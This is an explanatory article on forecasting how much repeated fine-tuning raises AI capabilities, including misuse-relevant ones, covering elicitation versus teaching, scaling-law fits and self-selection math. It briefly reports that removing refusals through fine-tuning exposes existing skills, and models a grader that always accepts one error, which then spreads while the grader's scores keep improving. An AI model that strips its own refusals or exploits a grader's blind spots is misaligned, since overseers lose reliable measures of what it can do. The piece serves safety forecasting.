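# Predictability of capability gains in AI models from repeated fine-tuning rounds

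## What is repeated, what is gained and what counts as a forecast

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model. Anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can fine-tune it many times, each time keeping whatever scored best. Most of the resulting gains are welcome, but some are in misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning skills that would help someone cause serious harm, chiefly in biology and in breaking into computers. For these capabilities, it matters whether a developer can predict how much the next stretch of training will improve them. It matters most when the weights are public, because nobody can recall such a model after release and its safeguards are easier to remove, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, points out.

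### How a round works

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers run enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjust its weights until it has learned broad patterns of language and fact. The result is called the base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

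Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of examples so that it produces similar outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs without needing worked examples. A scoring rule rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often do the scoring by checking the answer.

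Developers typically alternate between such training and testing until the model does what they want. Each cycle of training and testing is a round. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives enough numbers to follow one round from start to finish. The study is small (one author, one model with four billion parameters, school arithmetic), so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about large models.

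The round has four steps. First, the model generated eight solutions to each of 7,473 word problems, 59,784 in all. Zhang then selected solutions under two alternative rules. One kept every solution with the right final answer, which left 46,836. The stricter rule also recomputed the arithmetic and checked for contradictions between steps, which left 30,983. Zhang then fine-tuned the model separately on each set and tested the results on 1,319 problems outside the training set. The starting model scored 80.5%, and after one round the answer-only version scored 84.8% and the strict version 84.2%.

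The selection criterion is the rule that decides what goes into the next round, and the grader is whatever applies that rule. A grader can be an answer key, a set of written principles, a majority vote among the model's own answers, or the model itself acting as judge. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls the quality of this filtering a critical bottleneck and warns that a model that judges its own outputs may amplify its biases.

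Repeat the round and a lineage appears, a series of models each trained from the one before. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) writes it compactly:

$$M_t \to D_t \to M_{t+1}$$

In this system, model $M_t$ produces the raw material for the selected data $D_t$, and training on those data yields the next model. The original model $M_0$ filters the data in every round, so the grader stays fixed while the model being trained changes. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) instead uses a "teacher", a running average of the weights of the model in training, to write new problems each round and check them. The grader therefore improves as the model does. This complicates forecasting because round five differs from round one in how the data are selected as well as in the starting model.

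### Refusal, elicitation and teaching

Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of some misuse-relevant skill before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards. It may simply have stopped refusing to answer. It may already have had the ability and now show it reliably, in which case the training elicited the ability. Or the training may have taught it something it could not do before. We cannot tell which happened from the score alone, and further rounds of fine-tuning have very different effects in each case.

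Refusal is the easiest to separate, provided that the tester records it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) logs "cannot" and "will not" as separate outcomes. It counts an answer that only claims inability as a non-refusal, and a refusal without a stated reason as a refusal. The paper acknowledges that its refusal rates may change with these definitions. But a test that marks both kinds of answer as failures will show a jump in skill when the model has only become compliant. *Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of code-writing models, found that removing refusals exposed existing ability but did not add any.

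Elicitation is harder to define, since a model can in principle produce any string of text with some tiny probability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore define a model's accessible support as what it can produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. Training that makes such a rare success common is elicitation. Creating a capability, in their sense, means enabling the model to produce something within the budget that it previously could not, typically through search, tools or new information. On this view, the training method alone does not determine whether a capability is elicited or created. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions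 can create abilities, and reinforcement learning can merely amplify existing ones.

Elicitation can produce a sudden jump in score as training pressure rises steadily, even if the model gains no new ability. Reinforcement learning commonly includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. At the optimum, the log-odds between two answers shift by the difference in their rewards divided by the strength of the penalty. If a good answer starts out a thousand times rarer than a bad one, that quotient must reach about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, for the two to become equally likely. The good answer has about 27% of their combined probability when the quotient is 5.9, and about 73% when it is 7.9.

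To tell elicitation from teaching by measurement, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count the information that a model takes from its training data. Go through the examples in order. Before training on each one, note how much probability the model gives to the correct answer and convert that into bits: a probability of one half costs one bit, one eighth costs three. Then subtract what the finished model would need, on average, for a fresh example of the same kind. The sum of the differences is the excess description length, or EDL:

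$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;L_{\text{final}}\Big]$$

Here $p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability of the correct answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ after training on the first $i-1$ examples, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the average number of bits needed to encode the answer to an unseen example using the finished model. If encoding four examples during training takes 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the finished model averages half a bit per unseen example, the EDL is 7 − 4 × 0.5 = 5 bits. With random labels there is nothing general to learn, and the expected EDL is zero however long the training runs.

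In elicitation, the total EDL is small relative to the improvement, and the EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, because the first few examples show the model which of its abilities to apply and the rest add little. In teaching, the EDL per example may rise for a while before it falls. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a toy task that needs many separate concepts, where the model generalises only once it has seen them all. With 100 equally likely concepts, seeing them all takes about 519 random examples on average. Examples near the end of this process contribute more than those near the beginning.

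*Bits That Count* measured EDL in experiments across several model families and task types. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in some cases a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. No one has yet shown a similar shortcut for teaching, and Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes acquiring new knowledge from small, specialised collections of text as still highly data-inefficient.

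A large gain in the first round is therefore weak evidence of large gains later. If it came from elicitation, the easiest gains may already have been made. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that testers have brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release. Evaluators try to find such abilities earlier, either by prompting a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to assist with any request, or by fine-tuning the model on the skill being tested. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes these two families of methods. If a forecast starts from a poorly elicited score, it will count gains from the tester's later elicitation efforts as improvements in the model.

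Part of the gain in Zhang's experiment may have come from shorter answers. The test cut answers off at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and the training solutions had to fit within 1,536, so a model that tended to reason at length could have gained points just by learning to finish in time.

EDL has limits as a forecasting tool. Donoway and colleagues developed it only for supervised fine-tuning, and its value depends on the training algorithm. It also requires the finished model's test results, so it can be calculated only after a round ends. They list as an open question whether its trend can predict how high a capability will eventually go. An average can also hide a narrow skill. If training saves three bits on 1% of the test questions, the average improves by only 0.03 bits per question, although those questions may be the ones that matter for misuse.

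### Direction, size, threshold and side effects

Forecasting the gain can mean answering at least four questions: whether the score will rise or fall, by how much, in which round it will cross a given threshold, and what will happen to the model's other abilities. Zhang ran five rounds under several selection rules, and the results show that answering one of these questions can leave the next unanswered.

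Even whether the score rises or falls depends on how many rounds ahead one forecasts. Without filtering, the score rose from 80.5% to 82.1% in the first round, then fell to 73.2% by the fifth. Both filtered versions ended above their starting score, so a forecast of improvement would have been right for each, but the sizes of their gains were harder to predict. The answer-only version was slightly ahead after round one, yet it gained 5.3 points over five rounds while the strict version gained 10.5.

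Predicting when a model will cross a threshold is harder still. The answer-only version peaked at 86.6%, crossing an 86% threshold in round two but never reaching 87%. That one-point difference is within the noise, since repeated runs of the same test varied by one to two points. As a rule of thumb, the error in the predicted round is the error in the predicted score divided by the gain per round, so it grows without limit as the curve flattens. This is a problem for any rule on when to retest a model, which depends on the predicted round.

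Side effects need their own forecast because target scores don't measure them. Zhang also tested every version on 500 harder mathematics problems not used in training. Selection by majority vote finished slightly behind answer-checking on the school problems (85.1% against 85.8%) but ahead on the harder ones (48.0% against 46.2%). The second gap is nine problems out of 500, too few to support a conclusion.

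Gains were also uneven in other model lineages. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learned over several rounds to rewrite formal proofs. One measure of quality peaked in the second round and two others in the third, and further rounds brought a plateau or a decline. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a model that grades answers about images improved by an average of 10% in the first round and 3% in each later round, but some skills converged quickly and others moved erratically. Even an accurate forecast of the average would have predicted several of these skills poorly.

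### What makes a test of a forecast fair

A forecaster should fix the forecast before training starts, including the test, the number of rounds and the method of elicitation. Otherwise it is too easy to choose a curve after seeing which one fits. The forecast should include an interval, such as "80% likely to lie between 86 and 90", because without one readers can't tell a near miss from a serious error. It should be scored only on results that weren't used to make it. It should also beat a simple baseline, most naturally "no further change", which requires no modelling and does well whenever a lineage has reached its plateau.

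Interval forecasts need a scoring rule that rewards narrow intervals but penalizes those that miss the result. A standard rule for 80% intervals adds the interval's width to ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. A forecast of whether a model will cross a threshold is a probability, and squared error is enough to score it. If the model crosses the threshold, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 0% scores 1.

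For example, we can forecast round five from Zhang's scores up to round two by assuming no further change, by repeating the last round's change three times, or by halving the change every round. Each forecast has an interval of two points either side, which is roughly the noise of the test. The numbers in brackets are the interval scores.

| Selection rule | Start, round 1, round 2 | No further change | Same change each round | Change halves each round | Actual round 5 |
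|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5, 82.1, 81.2 | 81.2 (64) | 78.5 (37) | 80.4 (56) | 73.2 |
| Correct answer | 80.5, 84.8, 86.2 | 86.2 (4) | 90.4 (30) | 87.4 (4) | 85.8 |
| Correct answer and sound working | 80.5, 84.2, 86.7 | 86.7 (27) | 94.2 (16) | 88.9 (5) | 91.0 |

This exercise fails the first requirement because the outcomes were public before anyone chose the three rules, but it shows how much the baseline matters. "No further change" is as good as the halving rule and far better than the straight line under answer-checking, but it is the worst of the three under the stricter selection. The halving rule has the lowest total, but three trajectories from one small model don't justify adopting it.

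All three methods miss the collapse in the top row by a wide margin. After two rounds, the unfiltered lineage still scored above its starting point, and one small dip was the only sign of a coming fall. The lack of any filter for the model's mistakes was a better reason to expect a collapse than the scores so far.

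## Curves that relate gains to data, model size and compute

A rule such as "the gain halves every round" fixes the shape of a training curve in advance. With enough measurements, a forecaster can estimate the shape from them instead. The resulting formulas, called scaling laws, relate a model's performance to the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the model's weights) or the computation used in training. The forecaster fits the formula to small or short training runs and uses it to predict the performance of a larger one.

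### Fine-tuning data and model size

The earlier laws for fine-tuning predict loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared pretrained models with models of the same size trained only on the target data. On a fixed dataset, the models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as model size increased, because they ran short of data, while the pretrained models kept improving, though more slowly.

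Hernandez and colleagues measured this advantage in units of data. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss with 1 million tokens of fine-tuning data, and a fresh model of the same size needs 10 million. Pretraining has then contributed the equivalent of 9 million tokens, the "effective data transferred" $D_T$. As long as fine-tuning data are scarce, this quantity follows a power law:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

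Here $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Hernandez and colleagues believe the exponents reflect how general the model is and how close the pretraining text is to the target text.

If $\alpha$ is below 1, pretraining gives the largest proportional advantage when there is little fine-tuning data. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, increasing the fine-tuning data from 1 to 4 million tokens would double the transferred data from 9 to 18 million. The pretrained model would then match one trained from scratch on 22 million tokens, which is 5.5 times its fine-tuning data, down from ten times.

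*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines the transfer gap as what remains of a law of this kind in the limit of infinite pretraining. For a specialised skill, a wide gap would mean that additional general pretraining is a poor substitute for examples of that skill.

*When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) combines fine-tuning data with model size, using tests of translation and summarisation. For any one model size, a power law in the data describes the loss well. To bring in size, one can add a second term for it or multiply the two effects together. The multiplicative version generalised better:

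$$L(N,D_F)=\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}D_F^{\beta}}+L_\infty$$

$L$ is the loss after fine-tuning, $L_\infty$ is the part that more data or a larger model cannot remove, and $a$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are again fitted constants, with values specific to this formula. Doubling the data removes the same fraction of the reducible loss (the part above $L_\infty$) at every model size. With $\beta = 0.2$, that fraction would be 13%. The formula also implies that a small model with unlimited data would perform as well as a large one, which is hard to believe and is a good reason to use the formula only near the range of the fit.

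Neither law predicts when a model will pass a test, because the same fall in loss can change the model's score a lot or not at all, depending on which predictions improved.

### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the reward often is the test score, so researchers can fit the score directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

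$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$C$ is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour). $R(C)$ is the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeed, after that much training. $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is its ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the pass rate climbs.

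In their main experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the reward rises almost linearly at first and only later follows the sigmoid. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

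Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extrapolated it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 45,000. In both cases the later scores lay close to the curve, at up to 2 and 2.8 times the compute used for the fit.

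The first half of the long run gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the whole run gave 0.655. This shift of one percentage point suggests that the forecast error was small, although it doesn't measure that error directly. Khatri and colleagues also quote a margin of 0.02 for the ceiling, but this comes from the spread between three runs of one recipe and doesn't measure extrapolation error.

Such a forecast is easier when little improvement is still to come. Well past the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to $1/C^{B}$. The long run had a fitted $B$ of 1.7, so each doubling of compute would remove about 69% of that distance. With that $B$, a model at five times the midpoint compute has already made 94% of its eventual gain, and doubling its training brings it to 98%. A forecast of "no further change" would also do well there. Forecasting from low on the curve is harder, but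 more useful to anyone who wants early warning.

The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, $R = A - D/C^{B}$ with $D$ a constant, to the long run. Fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning every problem solved. Without the points below 5,000 hours, the estimate fell to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. This comparison slightly favours the sigmoid, because the search for its ceiling covered only values from 0.45 to 0.80 and so could not have returned 1.0, but its estimate lies well inside that range.

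The ceiling also depends as much on the training recipe as on the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some recipes that looked better at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. The grader also limits gains, and these limits can't be predicted from any curve.

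The baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers ran past the length limit. The sigmoid can only rise, so it cannot represent such a failure. The successful forecasts therefore depend on the run staying stable, and Khatri and colleagues had chosen their final recipe partly for its stability. In runs with small batches (few problems per update), scores on the 1,000 reserved problems kept improving while results on outside benchmarks stagnated, so a correct forecast of the reserved-problem scores would have been a poor guide to the benchmark results.

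### The unidentified ceiling

Most developers cannot afford to train until the curve flattens. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran into this with small models trained to play chess. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic lines of reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Most of the runs covered only the early part of the sigmoid. Shen and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably without runs long enough to reach the plateau. Only for their models with 20 million parameters did the data pin down the sigmoid well enough. They otherwise used a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

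$$R(C)=R_{\text{ref}}+b\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a chosen reference amount of compute, $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the fitted score at that amount, and $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. This log-linear law approximates the middle of a sigmoid but has no ceiling.

The end of the curve is hard to predict from its middle. For example, suppose a sigmoid starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.70, a midpoint of 10 arbitrary units of compute and an exponent of 1. A log-linear line can pass through its values at 3 and 30 units. So can a second sigmoid that also starts at 0.30 but has a ceiling of 1.00, a midpoint of about 45 units and an exponent of about 0.69.

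| Compute | Sigmoid, ceiling 0.70 | Log-linear line | Sigmoid, ceiling 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.482 |
| 30 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 60 | 0.643 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| 100 | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.743 |
| 1,000 | 0.696 | 0.916 | 0.927 |

Up to a compute of 30, the first sigmoid and the line differ by a tenth of a point at the values shown. The second sigmoid misses the middle value by less than two points, which ordinary noise could hide. At a compute of 1,000, the first sigmoid gives about 0.70 and the line about 0.92. Beyond a compute of roughly 2,500, the line would give impossible scores above 1.00.

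The row for 60, which is twice the fitted compute, matters most for judging the published tests. The first sigmoid and the line are only two points apart there, about the margin that Khatri and colleagues allow for differences between runs. A prediction at twice the fitted compute can therefore be correct without showing which curve will hold at thirty times.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the same ambiguity in real training runs. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and added 5,000 coding problems in a second run. They fitted both laws to benchmark scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range, and each accounted for roughly 85% to 99% of the variation in scores on individual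 benchmarks.

When extrapolated, the line matched the mathematics run more closely than the sigmoid did. The mixed run flattened, so the sigmoid matched it better on several benchmarks and on the average, while the line overshot by a growing margin. The quality of the fit at step 200 gave little indication of whether a run would flatten. Both laws predicted mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores were less predictable, and single benchmarks were less stable than their average. This test was broader than that of Khatri and colleagues, who fitted their curves to problems of the same kind as the training problems.

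Some of the fitted ceilings were uninformative. For the mathematics run, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, was 1.000, the highest value the procedure allowed. The model scored 35% on that benchmark at step 200, and the fitted midpoint was beyond a million GPU-hours. For the mixed run, the fitted ceiling on the same benchmark was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in training steps, although both fits used the same scores.

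Cheng and colleagues also propose an explanation for why such simple curves fit. In their mathematical model, a language model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. They consider a phase of training in which reinforcement learning changes how often the model picks a valid strategy but not how well it carries the strategy out. Both laws then approximate the true curve over a limited interval, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square of the interval's width. In one example, where the probability of picking a valid strategy rises from 65% to 95%, the sigmoid is off by at most about 4.9 percentage points and the line by at most about 1.75.

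That guarantee holds only inside the interval, so it doesn't justify extrapolating. Even the fitted ceiling may differ from the score the model would finally reach. The derivation also describes something close to pure elicitation. It doesn't cover training that teaches the model to carry out a strategy it couldn't before, which is where forecasting a new misuse-relevant capability would matter most.

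### Forecasting abrupt gains from pretraining loss

All these curves can be fitted only once scores have started to improve. On some tasks, small models score no better than chance, and scores start to rise only once models pass a certain scale, a pattern researchers call emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to forecast emergence by fine-tuning models that still fail the task. Fine-tuning makes the rise begin in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data strengthens this effect.

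They describe the rise with a flat line that bends upwards:

$$S(L)=s\cdot\max(E-L,\,0)+b_0$$

$S$ is the score on the task and $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, which serves as the measure of scale. $b_0$ is the score before the rise, $s$ is the slope after it, and $E$ is the loss at which it begins. A second formula describes how this point moves with the amount of fine-tuning data $D$:

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+c$$

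where $k$, $\alpha$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Snell and colleagues take copies of a small model saved at different stages of pretraining, fine-tune them on different amounts of data and fit all the constants together. They then extrapolate $D$ down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should begin to manage the task without fine-tuning.

With made-up constants $\alpha=1$, $k=0.05$ and $c=1.70$, and natural logarithms, a model fine-tuned on 6,400 examples would begin to improve at a loss of 2.14, and one fine-tuned on 400 examples at 2.00. For a prompt with six examples, the formula gives 1.79. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 would see no improvement from prompting, but could measure the two fine-tuning thresholds and use them to estimate the one for prompting.

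Snell and colleagues tried this on benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, common sense and grammatical judgement. They fitted the law to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the true point (a nat is a unit of loss, about 1.44 bits). They also measured how early the method works by leaving out the later copies of the small model. Forecasts succeeded with a lead of 4.3 times the compute for general knowledge and 3.9 times for arithmetic, but only 2.3 times for grammar and 1.9 times for common sense. For arithmetic, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, so the exact lead depends partly on noise.

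They also applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems. They forecast that improvement would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check this forecast. They contrast their fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for skills that models had already begun to show.

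The shift caused by fine-tuning matters for misuse, because a model that fails a test when a developer prompts it may pass after someone with its weights fine-tunes it on a few hundred examples. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning elicits an existing ability or speeds up the development of a new one, and their forecast doesn't depend on the answer.

Their method assumes that pretraining loss is a good guide to what a model can do. Later evidence on this assumption is mixed. Shen and colleagues provide support from their chess models, which they trained with 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They extend the log-linear law so that its constants depend on the pretrained model:

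$$R(C_{\text{RL}},N,T)=f\big(L_{\text{pt}}\big)+g(N,T)\,(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function $f$ gives the score at the reference compute, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase.

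The models' ranking by pretraining loss nearly matched their ranking after reinforcement learning, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest reference compute and 0.99 at the largest. Pretraining loss was a weaker guide to scores before reinforcement learning. This may be because those early scores partly reflect how well the first fine-tuning stage elicited each model's abilities, and further training evens this out. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, the law also predicted the missing run well. But that run came from the same set of models and budgets as the rest, so this is an easier test than forecasting a larger model. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics across 14 stages of pretraining.

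Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined a wider range of tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found much less regularity. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related pretraining loss to task scores by the law $y=a\,e^{cx}+b$, where $y$ is the score, $x$ measures prediction error on a validation text and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. This law gives a straight line when $y$ is plotted against $e^{cx}$. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed such a line closely. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, varied noisily or showed no trend.

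This figure doesn't directly measure gains from fine-tuning, and it isn't the share of tasks that anyone could forecast. It counts abrupt jumps as failures of the linear law, though Snell and colleagues try to predict such jumps. Scores that fall with scale are a bigger problem for their method, because its bent line can't slope downward.

Lourie and colleagues also show that apparently minor choices change the result. On a reading task, models pretrained on two different datasets followed the same curve with one validation text, but one dataset looked clearly better with another text. On a second task, the ranking reversed. This matters for another use that Snell and colleagues propose for their method, which is to compare pretraining datasets by when a skill will emerge. They correctly predicted which of two model series would improve first, but measured scale by loss on a single validation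 text.

Some irregularity comes from measuring too narrow a range. The question-answering benchmark BoolQ showed no trend in one study, but did show one in another study whose models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues conclude that people should establish that a task scales predictably in their own setting before relying on a fitted law.

### Data, model size and compute taken separately

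The early laws for fine-tuning data agree that each further example reduces loss by less than the one before. The content of the data can matter more than the quantity. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained on 48,000 mathematics problems scored 33.1% at step 200 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while one trained on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems scored 46.2%. The fitted ceilings were 0.361 and 0.466. There was only one run of each kind, so chance differences between seeds could explain part of the gap. But a forecaster who assumed that the ceiling fitted to the first run depended only on the model would have badly underestimated the second.

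Pretraining data also affect how fast models improve in later training. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.84, so token count alone leaves about 30% of the variation in these gains unexplained. The relation also did not hold on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to a perfect score.

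Larger models generally do better, but the effect of size is hard to isolate. In the chess experiments, parameter count had only a weak positive effect on the rate of improvement when the number of pretraining tokens was fixed. Khatri and colleagues report a much larger difference. Their mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, but the two models also differ in design, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage.

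In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings a roughly equal gain, but gains are smaller near the ceiling. The gain also depends on the starting model. Shen and colleagues looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For their models with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning grew from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Starting reinforcement learning early from a weak model was a poor use of compute.

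These gains are for single attempts. When the chess models had 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger ones. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised the single-attempt score from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%, a drop of two problems out of thirty that could easily be chance. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the model rarely succeeded at first, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. A curve fitted to single attempts doesn't predict the score for many attempts, which matters to someone who can make many attempts and check the results.

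Most of these laws for reinforcement learning come from mathematics and code, and none was fitted to a test of misuse-relevant skill. Snell and colleagues mention biological risk and malicious software as reasons to want forecasts, but they tested their method on ordinary benchmarks. Constants fitted to competition problems have no obvious meaning for laboratory knowledge or hacking. Even the general shape of the curve is uncertain for these skills, because coding and planning were much less predictable than mathematics in the runs by Cheng and colleagues.

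The sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues describes a fixed model trained on fixed data, and more compute in their experiments meant more passes over the same problems. When a model is fine-tuned repeatedly on data that change every round, each round may start a new curve with a different ceiling.

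## Repeated selection from a model's own outputs

When the training data change every round, the cheapest source of new data is the model itself. A developer fine-tunes the model on its answers that a grader accepts, as in Zhang's experiment, so the next model gives those kinds of answers more often. The grader can only change the proportions of answers that the model already gives, so in simple cases we can calculate the gain in advance.

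### How selection changes the odds

Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the grader accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 66% of the accepted answers are right. If each new model reproduces the mix of accepted answers it was trained on, the share of right answers rises to about 90% after a second round and 97.5% after a third.

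The pattern is simpler in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Write $p_t$ for the share of right answers after $t$ rounds, and $a$ and $b$ for the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader accepts. Then:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $a/b$ is 4.5, so the odds multiply by 4.5 every round. The score rises by 36 points, then 24, then 8, following an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoids of reinforcement learning. When the score is near its maximum, each round divides the remaining errors by about 4.5.

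The table shows how the percentage of right answers develops with this grader under five different assumptions.

| Assumption | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 | Round 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies the accepted mix fully | 30 | 66 | 90 | 97.5 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| It moves only halfway towards that mix | 30 | 48 | 64 | 77 | 85 | 99 | 100 |
| It copies fully, but training spoils 5% of right answers | 30 | 63 | 84 | 91 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
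| It never gives a right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The grader always accepts one rare kind of error | 30 | 65 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 91 | 48 |

A model that only partly learns to copy its selected outputs in each round improves more slowly, but its maximum accuracy stays the same. Damage from training lowers that maximum, because accuracy stops rising once each round makes as many right answers wrong as selection adds.

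Selection can make right answers more common only if the model already gives some. If it gives none, the accepted set consists entirely of wrong answers that got past the grader, and training makes those more common. A right answer can also be too rare to select. If the model gives it 1% of the time and makes eight attempts per question, it appears for only about 8% of such questions.

In the last row, 1% of the first model's answers contain an error that the grader always accepts. The grader accepts these answers slightly more often than right answers, so the ratio of these answers to right ones grows by a ninth every round. The share of right answers still rises at first, because selection also removes ordinary errors. It peaks at about 95% in round four and falls below half by round 33. Over the same period, the share of answers that the grader accepts rises from 90% to 95%, so a developer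 who watches only the grader sees steady improvement.

The calculation applies to one question at a time, so average scores are a poor basis for a forecast. A model that is right 30% of the time on each question can approach 100%. A model that is right 60% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest also averages 30%, but selection alone can raise its score only to 50%. It can go further only if training on the first half helps with the second. Sampling many answers to each question before training would show the difference.

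### The gap between answering and checking

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied models that grade their own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that the grader's selection makes before any training:

$$\text{gap}=J(\text{accepted answers})-J(\text{all answers})$$

where $J$ is average accuracy. In the example above, the first gap is 36 points. The gaps that Song and colleagues measured were much smaller. They sampled 128 answers per question from a range of base models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 got 53.2% of its answers to school arithmetic problems right. When it reasoned about each answer and then judged it right or wrong, the gap was 4.1 points. That corresponds to multiplying the average odds by about 1.18.

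The gap can be measured before training, so it serves as a forecast of the next round's gain if the forecaster has an answer key for the test questions. The forecast was too low in the first round for two of the four models in the repeated experiment, because fine-tuning also taught them to put answers in the required format.

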